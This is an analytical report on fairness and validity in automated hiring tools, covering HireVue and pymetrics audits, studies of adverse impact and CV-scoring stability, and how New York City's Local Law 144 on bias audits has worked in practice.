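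In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado filed a complaint with the state's civil rights agency and the EEOC about a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to HR Dive, a trade news site, a deaf, Indigenous woman who worked in customer service at Intuit, a financial software company, had to use the platform when she applied for a promotion. The complaint alleges that she asked for captions produced by a person so that she could follow the instructions and questions, and that Intuit refused and then rejected her because of her communication style. The ACLU argues that HireVue's system performs worse for deaf and non-White speakers, and that both companies broke disability and race discrimination laws.

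Both companies say the complaint is "entirely without merit". HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, no software scored the candidate, so her case isn't evidence about automated scoring. She may still not have had a fair chance to understand the interview. An accurate scoring model can't correct for a candidate missing part of a question, so employers need to check access separately from scoring.

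### Are human interviewers fairer?

Human prejudice in hiring is well documented. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 field experiment in which identical résumés received 50% more callbacks with White-sounding names than with African American-sounding ones.

Avery and colleagues compared how recruiters and a commercial tool scored the same interview candidates, 59% of whom were men. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter but only 48% of the software's. Women's selection rate was about 85% of men's under the recruiters' scores, while men's rate was about 64% of women's under the software's. The software would therefore have failed the four-fifths rule, with men as the disadvantaged group.

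It isn't clear which list was fairer. The recruiters watched or listened to the candidates, so they could have reacted to a voice or face that the software never processed. The software may instead have favoured a way of speaking that is more common among women. Women were also less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews, so those who did may have been unusually strong candidates. That could explain why women scored well, but not why the recruiters and the software disagreed about the same people.

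Following the candidates for a year didn't resolve this. Neither the software's scores nor the recruiters' predicted new jobs significantly better for one sex or ethnic group than another. But a score can predict equally well within each group and still favour one of them, because adding half a point to every woman's score, for example, would leave the correlation among women unchanged. The employers who later hired these candidates may themselves have been prejudiced.

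### Does narrowing a gap make scores less accurate?

In principle, narrowing a gap need not cost much accuracy. Suppose supervisors' ratings of two equally large groups differ by d. The highest correlation with those ratings that a score can have while giving both groups the same average is

1 / √(1 + d²/4)

If two groups differ in performance by a medium gap of 0.5 standard deviations, a score that shows no gap between them can still predict performance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. This is possible because most of the variation in performance is between people in the same group.

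Real models lose more than this because the features that predict a person's group are often useful for scoring too. Booth and colleagues repeatedly removed the features that best predicted a person's sex until the rest predicted it no better than chance. This left only eight of the 125 voice measurements. In the model that combined words, voices and faces, the removal raised the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.87 and made the model equally accurate for men and women, but it lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.46 to 0.38. A model that used only words, with no features removed, also had an impact ratio of 0.87, and its correlation was 0.45.

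At Amazon, training with a demographic parity loss slightly reduced ethnic gaps and lowered the correlation with human ratings by an average of 0.04. Liu and colleagues suspect the correlation fell so little partly because the adjustment removed some raters' biases. If so, the software's lower agreement with those raters was an improvement. They also note that the gaps were fairly small to begin with, and that most minority groups had few members in the data.

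Anzenberg and colleagues argue that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. They work for Eightfold, which sells software that matches résumés to jobs. They compared Eightfold's model with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real applications, and it was better at identifying candidates who had gone on to an interview or offer. Its lowest impact ratio for race was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for the best language model.

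This shows that one model can do better than another on both counts, but not that a given model's gap can be narrowed without making it less accurate. Eightfold had trained its model on hiring data, while the language models received only a prompt. Accuracy was measured against employers' decisions, so the study can't show who would have done the job well.

Whether a small loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on what caused the gap. Giving both groups the same average score corrects an error if supervisors underrate one group out of prejudice, but it underrates the better-performing group if the difference in performance is real. The correlation with supervisors' ratings would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

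At HireVue, two psychologists compared models with different penalties and chose ones that had small score gaps between groups and still agreed with human raters nearly as well. That is a reasonable compromise, but an employer that buys the scores also accepts the psychologists' choice. The employer could ask to see the score gaps and the correlations with human ratings for the rejected models.

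## What have independent audits found?

Most of the published evidence on HireVue's scores comes from HireVue itself. Outside audits could give employers a second opinion, but people use the word "audit" for anything from a series of conversations with a vendor's staff to a close reading of its code. The value of an audit depends on who paid for it, what the vendor let the auditor see, and whether the auditor tested validity. An audit that looks only at selection rates can't show that scores are valid, because random scores would also pass.

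Independent auditors have studied hiring games and CV software more closely than interview software. Their results show what can go wrong when many employers use the same vendor, but not whether interview scores are accurate.

### Two audits that HireVue paid for

HireVue hired two outside auditors in 2020, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). One was O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

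ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the software's ready-made assessments for graduates and other early-career candidates. These assessments used recorded interviews and games to score candidates on eight competencies, including communication and team orientation. The employer ranked candidates by score, invited the highest to an in-person interview, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest. ORCAA did not examine custom assessments, which predict outcomes specific to an employer, such as sales.

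The auditors mainly asked people how the software could fail them. They spoke to HireVue's staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then worked out remedies with the company. They concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". They also reported that the models accurately predict the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give. This convergent evidence does not show whether the models predict job performance.

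Some of the problems ORCAA describes would not show up in a table of pass rates. About 5% of videos went to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the percentage differed between ethnic groups. Very short answers such as "I don't know" were a major cause, and minority candidates gave them more often. HireVue made the rates of human review more equal by having the software score short answers too. But this also took human review away from people who might have benefited from it, and ORCAA doesn't report what scores the software gave them. HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through.

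ORCAA accepted HireVue's word that it was carrying out the remedies. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* adds that the auditors examined HireVue's documents but did not analyse its data or test its models. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told the news site The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affects people (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021).

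Critics objected most to how HireVue publicised the result. HireVue called the audited assessment "representative" in its press release and in a blog post, *Industry leadership*. ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". Brookings says HireVue misrepresented the audit, and The Markup reports that many people dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

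HireVue replied that its press release had named the specific scenario and that anybody could read the report. Zuloaga said that ORCAA had asked to study a single case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. The first point is fair, but the word "representative" still contradicts the auditor. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report. This made checking harder than it should have been.

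### The audit that came closest to job performance

The other auditor was Richard Landers, an organizational psychologist at the University of Minnesota, who compared HireVue's methods with professional standards for hiring tests. According to the executive summary that HireVue (2020) later released, he spent 18 hours in meetings and reading documents, took the assessments as a candidate would, and collected 983 pages of material. He concluded that HireVue met or exceeded industry standards and found no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach.

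HireVue gave Landers a summary of 20 studies, covering 83,569 people, in which scores had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.47 with various outcomes. That is about twice the 0.24 that Liff and colleagues later published for five employers. HireVue described the outcomes only with labels such as "job performance" and "turnover", and Landers complained that he couldn't tell what they consisted of. He recommended putting this evidence in the company's technical manuals. He didn't recalculate the correlations, and he warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he received.

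HireVue also told Landers about a cosmetics retailer whose staff sold more after the company adopted the software. Average units sold rose by 0.24 standard deviations between 2017 and 2019. Landers points out that the economy was also improving then, so the software may not have caused the increase.

Landers found no significant adverse impact, but HireVue had calculated the pass rates with a cut-off at the 34th percentile, which lets about two-thirds of candidates through. An employer with a stricter cut-off could get a much lower impact ratio from the same scores. Landers recommended checking separately for adverse impact among each customer's applicants.

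*Independent audit affirms the scientific foundation of HireVue assessments* (Mondragon, 2021), an announcement by HireVue's chief psychologist, quotes the favourable verdict and mentions plans to strengthen the validity evidence. It doesn't mention that Landers couldn't tell what the scores had predicted, or that he found agreement between HireVue's human raters "a bit lower than desirable".

### Inside the code of a games vendor

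pymetrics, the games vendor, gave its auditors much more access. Its software compares how applicants play a set of online games with how an employer's best current staff play them. In summer 2020, computer scientists from Northeastern University checked the company's claim that every model passes the four-fifths rule before an employer uses it.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that they received the programming notebooks for seven finished models and the data behind one of them. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from recent work. The auditors also watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the notebooks matched normal practice.

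The code calculated impact ratios correctly and did not use race or sex to make predictions. The auditors then tested whether a dishonest employer could cheat the system by submitting data from staff of only one demographic group, or by having one employee play the games 50 times and passing the results off as those of 50 people. Every attempt produced either a model that passed the fairness test or no model.

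The auditors found one gap in pymetrics' technical safeguards, which did not stop an employee from skipping the bias test and releasing a biased model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second employee's review, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

pymetrics paid for this work, but as a grant to the university, in full, before it saw the results. The auditors kept the right to publish whatever they found, apart from trade secrets, and Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, has posted the contract and budget. The arrangement wasn't entirely at arm's length, since four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper. The university team wrote the final report alone, though. In that report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, they say that pymetrics passed.

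The test it passed was narrow. The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard, and they did not examine combined groups such as Black women. They also didn't investigate whether the games measure anything useful or predict job performance, which they describe as "beyond our capabilities" as computer scientists.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

A model can pass a fairness test before release and still fail it with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could not edit or veto the research.

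Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants relative to White applicants, is 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported similar pooled results and found no cause for concern.

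But people apply for particular jobs, and US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data to test (about 82 positions), and against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 (about 47). With hundreds of tests, some positions would show adverse impact by chance, so the researchers used a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, the figures would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

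The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the software had recommended these candidates at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

An invented example shows how pooling can hide this. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Job | Black applicants who advance | White applicants who advance | Impact ratio |
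|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 360 of 600 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.86 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance, but the pooled figure passes. More of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where everyone had a better chance, which raised their overall rate. Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out.

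This arithmetic applies to both games and interview scores, including the small gaps that HireVue reports across many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate ratios for each position. The official guidance on New York City's bias audits does not appear to require this.

The results don't contradict the earlier code audit. pymetrics tested each model on a reference group of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group, but the people who apply for a bank's analyst job are a different group. If the White applicants play the games more like the bank's current staff than White players in general do, a gap can appear that was absent in the reference group. The code audit covered only testing before release, not pymetrics' yearly checks on models in use.

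About 60% of applicants did not state their race, which limits what the study can show. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact, because the same models also screened these applicants and because the analysis excluded positions where too few applicants answered. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected. The percentage of positions with adverse impact is less certain, since people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

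A more serious limitation is that the study did not test validity. The researchers found large differences in who advanced, but they had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well anyone later did the job, so they could not tell whether the software was wrong about the people it rejected.

### Rejected by every employer

A candidate rejected by one company may not be assessed afresh by another that uses the same vendor. The vendor pymetrics kept each candidate's game results for 330 days and reused them whenever she applied elsewhere. At least 42 of its models served positions at more than one company, so a candidate who applied within that period for two positions sharing a model would get the same result for both.

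Bommasani and colleagues found that the software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied to four positions, it rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, those figures would be about 3% and only about 0.02%. In a more careful comparison that used each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found that far more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce.

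The researchers attribute the excess of total rejections to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. For comparison, they analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If ten employers used ten unrelated tests that all judged people perfectly, they would still reject the same weak candidates, and rejection by all ten would be much more common than expected by chance. Some of the excess at pymetrics could therefore reflect real differences between applicants, but nobody can say how much without data on their ability.

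The researchers simulated how 495 pymetrics models would have assessed 939 applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, which is somewhat reassuring, although nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the simulated applicants applied only to a plausible range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A model's recommendation also only moved an applicant on to a recruiter.

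Few people were in this position during the study, because the average applicant made only 1.24 applications through pymetrics. The risk grows as a vendor gains customers, and HireVue has many customers.

Interviews may link employers' decisions less closely than stored game results do, because a candidate can record new answers. HireVue's scores for the same competency correlate at about 0.72 across occasions. At that correlation, if two employers both score teamwork and each rejects the bottom third of similar applicants, the second would reject about two-thirds of those the first rejected, compared with one-third if the decisions were unrelated. Any reliable score will produce some of this repetition, but the repetition does much more harm when the score is consistently wrong.

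### CV tools that change their minds

Auditors without a vendor's help can't see its code or training data, but they can test reliability by submitting the same person twice.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) used this approach to test Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that produce personality profiles from the text of CVs and LinkedIn pages. The researchers included Hilke Schellmann, the journalist who had passed an English test in German. Both products were substantially unstable. Crystal, for example, often gave the same CV different scores depending on whether it was a PDF or plain text.

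The names of the scores were also inconsistent. Both products use DiSC, a commercial personality scheme whose four letters stand for traits. In the official DiSC documentation, C stands for "Conscientiousness", but Humantic AI says it stands for "Calculativeness". An employer looking for a careful accountant might want conscientiousness but have doubts about calculativeness.

Newer products have similar problems. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, two recruitment platforms that score CVs. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group signed up for free trials as an employer and created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. It then sent the same CV to each listing under a different test candidate's name.

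Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that scores varied on both platforms. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Both platforms also gave higher scores to a CV that ChatGPT had written from the job description, even though the CV named no employer or university. The group also tried Talenteria's AI video interviews and found significant limitations.

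The experiment used only two jobs and a few CVs, so it can't show how often real applicants get an unlucky score. But a small sample is enough to show that the scores are unstable, because identical CVs for identical jobs should get identical scores.

In its reply, Talenteria (2026) agreed that such tools should be transparent and that people should oversee them. It described its product as support for recruiters and "not as a replacement". Manatal says on its website that its AI features are still being tested. Neither point helps a recruiter much, because she sees only one score and cannot tell that a second submission would have produced a different one.

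A stable tool might still rank the wrong person higher. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this without hiring records. They had language models write a CV to meet the requirements of each of 186 real job advertisements. They then made better versions by adding preferred qualifications and worse versions by removing required ones. A valid screener should always pick the better CV of a pair.

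Given two CVs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one 96% of the time, where "better" means listing more of what the job advertisement asked for, but many of the nine models scored below 95%. The models struggled most when the two CVs were similar, and when the CVs were equally good, they often chose one instead of declining to choose. Because the test compares only what the CVs list, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model picks people who do the job well. Auditors could adapt the method to interviews by deleting the sentence in which a candidate says what she did for her team and checking that her teamwork score falls.

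### What a regulator looked for

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that make AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, and published the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them fully or in part.

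The ICO's main concern was how companies handle personal data. One set of its recommendations, for example, suggests checking how many candidates open the privacy notice before an assessment collects their data. That check doesn't test whether a score is valid.

British employers use software to score interviews. The ICO's *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* describes tools that score competencies from written answers and interview transcripts, and others that predict a candidate's personality type from the language and tone of their speech.

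### Has an outside auditor tested interview scores against job performance?

None of these auditors did. The table compares what the vendors contributed and how far each audit went in testing validity:

| Auditor | Material examined | Vendor's role | Test of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | HireVue's documents on one use of its interviews and games | Hired the auditor | Agreement with human raters or other tests, from documents |
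| Landers | HireVue's documents, and the assessments as a candidate sees them | Hired the auditor | Review of HireVue's own studies |
| Wilson and colleagues | Code for seven pymetrics models, data for one | Paid in advance | None |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Records of 4.2 million pymetrics applications | Supplied data, with no veto | None |
| Rhea and colleagues | Personality scores from two products | None | Stability of scores |
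| Privacy International | CV scores from two products | None | Stability of scores |

Landers came closest, but he saw only summaries of the vendor's studies, not the data. The independent study by Avery and colleagues followed interview candidates for a year but didn't measure job performance either.

A proper test would need the vendor's scores, the employer's performance records and somebody qualified to analyse both. No audit so far has had all three. Landers had the training to judge a hiring test but not the raw data, while the computer scientists at Northeastern had data and code but considered job performance outside their expertise. Employers have little reason to share their performance records if the result might show that they have been rejecting good candidates.

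## What has New York City's bias-audit law revealed?

HireVue and pymetrics volunteered for their audits. Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on hiring software to have an independent auditor compare how the software treats each sex and racial group, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law of its kind in the world.

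Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits rarely show whether a particular employer's use of a tool is fair. The law doesn't require audits to show that the scores are valid. But it has given outsiders their first broad look at employers' figures and exposed some very poor auditing.

### Which tools count?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines its terms in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, label or recommendation, if a computer at least partly determined which inputs to use and how much weight to give each. Software that only transcribes an interview is exempt.

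Coverage also depends on how the employer uses the score. The law applies if an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgment. For example, the law would cover an employer that rejects every call-centre candidate who scores below 50 in the interview. If a second employer used the same software but based 30% of its decision on the interview score, 35% on the résumé and 35% on a recruiter's opinion, the law wouldn't apply and that employer would need no audit.

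Employers make this judgment themselves, and candidates have no formal way to challenge it. The employer, not the vendor, must arrange an audit. This requirement applies to jobs located in the city and, according to slides DCWP prepared for auditors, to fully remote jobs at companies whose only office is there.

### What must an employer do?

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or sell the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. The audit gives impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

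The employer must post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group and the number whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a notice on its website or in the job advertisement is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process. The rule doesn't require employers to offer one, although the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out". Some candidates, such as disabled people, may have a right to an alternative under other laws.

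Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500.

An employer that does all this can keep using the tool whatever the audit finds, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP illustrates its rule with an invented audit of software that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post those results and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

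Nor does the employer need any evidence that "culture fit" scores measure something real or predict who does the job well.

### The median and the real cut-off

The auditor compares groups' selection rates if the software selects which candidates advance, and their **scoring rates** if it scores candidates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. Its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

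The median is convenient because an auditor can use it for a tool whose customers set different cut-offs. But few employers with hundreds of applicants advance half of them, and a stricter cut-off usually lowers the ratio. In the earlier example of two groups averaging 0.2 standard deviations apart, the ratio was 0.84 when half of the higher-scoring group passed but 0.69 when only a tenth did. The ratio published in an audit would be close to 0.84, even if the employer's own cut-off produced 0.69.

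Comparing groups at the median can also hide a gap completely. Suppose two groups have the same median, but one group's scores are only 70% as spread out as the other's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. If the cut-off is set so that 10% of the more spread-out group pass, only 3.4% of the other group pass, and the ratio is 0.34.

### Few employers posted an audit

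In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for bias-audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each site, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask what the students had missed. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

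The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may not use such software, or may give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. It may also have done an audit and hidden it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

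The students who did the search didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Most of the employers they checked hire Cornell graduates, so the figures provide little evidence about warehouses or call centres.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may be more willing to post good results than bad ones. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8. Keeping a bad result secret breaks the law, but it may cost less than publishing it, since a rejected candidate could use the report in a lawsuit that costs more than the city's fines.

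### What auditors described

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law. Most of the auditors liked its aims but thought it worked badly. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that vendors and large employers had lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools it covers. The city kept a test of how heavily an employer relies on a score, although civil-society groups had asked it to drop the test because it would let employers exempt themselves.

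Auditors repeatedly had trouble getting data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them. Auditors also have a lot of freedom to choose which records to analyse. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

Auditors often guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which Groves and colleagues say the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex, so it assumed that half of its applicants were men and half were women, as in the general population. Assigning sex to applicants at random would make men and women appear to pass at almost the same rate, however unequal the real rates are.

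The interviewees also disagreed about auditors' independence. Some auditors sold clients advice on fixing their tools, while others thought an auditor should only assess the tools. Some early audits came from another department of the employer's company, which DCWP's rule does not allow.

The sixteen interviews revealed problems that a reader would not notice in a finished audit, because a table based on guessed or hand-picked data looks like any other. They are too few to show how common these problems are.

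### 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. There is no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, most covering one tool and one type of job. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 60% of the Fortune 100 reportedly used HireVue's algorithms in 2023. Some of those companies may not have used the algorithms for jobs in New York, or may have considered themselves exempt.

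Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios in 386, but they counted individual ratios rather than audits. A full audit covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups, and 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. In each of these three comparisons, the highest group's ratio is 1 by definition, which leaves 20 others. If each had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, 46% of audits would contain at least one.

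Small groups make low ratios more likely. In another of DCWP's invented examples, software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. None of the low ratios in the real audits came from comparing all men with all women, where the groups are usually large. The 53% figure therefore means that about half of the audits contain a result somebody should look into, not that half of the tools discriminate. The law doesn't require anyone to look into these results.

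**Invented data.** An employer with too few records may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated the candidates' scores with a random number function. Random scores come out about equal for every group, so these audits could not have detected bias in the tool. In another audit, every group had exactly the same selection rate in the test data.

**Shared results.** Most reports used real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. JetBlue, Pfizer, the bank Citizens and the retailer Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers' reports listed exactly the same number of applicants and the same impact ratio for the same group. DCI Consulting Group carried out all of these audits. The researchers call such results "silent duplicates" and think the reports probably draw on the same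 underlying analyses.

The law lets an employer rely on an audit that uses other companies' records if the employer has contributed its own or has never used the tool. But pooling employers' records can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics, and a reader of Pfizer's report can't tell how much of it reflects Pfizer's own data.

Some of the HireVue reports include more than the law requires. Burlington's, for example, gives separate results for candidates scoring in the top tier and in the top two tiers. An employer that invites only the top tier can therefore look up a ratio calculated at a cutoff close to its own, which the median would not provide.

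The researchers could not find the date of a tool's first use in 86% of audits, although the rule requires it, and could not identify the job in 62%. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How much can missing data matter?

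Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. An audit must say how many people it left out, but not whether they passed. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = known members who passed / (known members + unknown applicants)

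highest rate = (known members who passed + unknown applicants) / (known members + unknown applicants)

Suppose 45 of a group's 100 known members pass, the most selected group has a rate of 0.5, and the sex or race of 50 other applicants is unknown. The audit leaves those 50 out and reports a ratio of 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.90. The first three rows below follow the researchers' method. The last two add a piece of information that the employer would have, namely that 25 of the 50 unknown applicants passed:

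| Assumption | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the unknown applicants out | 45/100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All 50 belong to the group and fail | 45/150 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| All 50 belong to the group and pass | 95/150 = 0.63 | 1.27 |
| Only the 25 who failed belong to the group | 45/125 = 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Only the 25 who passed belong to the group | 70/125 = 0.56 | 1.12 |

The true ratio could therefore be between 0.60 and 1.27. A ratio above 1 would mean that this group had the highest selection rate. Publishing how many of the unknown applicants passed would narrow the range to between 0.72 and 1.12. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this number, which would take almost no extra work because the employer already has it.

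The extremes are unlikely, as the researchers acknowledge, because the unknown applicants will nearly always come from several groups. But a less extreme case could also bring the group's ratio below 0.8. This would happen if all 50 belonged to the group and fewer than 15 of them passed.

Under the most cautious assumption about applicants whose group is unknown, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If those applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the rest, the figure would be 28%. Both percentages show how often the published data are too incomplete to rule out adverse impact. They don't estimate how many tools have it.

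### How well has the city enforced the law?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the review called this enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

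Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI, the firm that audited the HireVue tools. They write that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. They add that DCWP had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts.

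The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). One caller was told to complain to the employer. A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the number of real complaints at two.

In its reply, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. But having only two complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because a candidate who never received a notice may not know that software scored her. Even if she knows, she can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

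DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer reviews of published audits, and more interviews and demonstrations of tools. But it declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to study why complaints are so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The first refusal matters most because employers that post no audit and send no notice are the least likely to attract complaints.

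The city may enforce the law more strictly. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run DCWP since early 2026, with more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. These are signs of intent, and penalties under Local Law 144 would be better evidence of stricter enforcement. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

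### The case for the law

The law has produced new data. Until 2023, outsiders usually depended on vendors for information on how different groups fared under an employer's software, and vendors chose what to release. Gerchick and colleagues have put the results of all 116 audits into a public dataset. Researchers could discover the random test data and the identical results only because employers had to publish their audits.

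The law may also have changed how some employers behave. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the work had prompted clients to think about responsible AI and given them a shared language to discuss it. These benefits are modest, and the evidence for them comes from companies and auditors describing their own conduct.

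Using less software doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer. In the study by Avery and colleagues, recruiters' scores favoured men, while the software's favoured women. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters, so a New York candidate who asks for a person instead of software can't compare the recruiters' ratios with the software's.

Several of the proposed fixes are simple. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, a standard format that includes the tool's version number, and results that reflect the cut-offs employers actually use. Wright and colleagues would cover any tool that reduces a candidate's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would close the largest gap, because the second call-centre employer would also need an audit.

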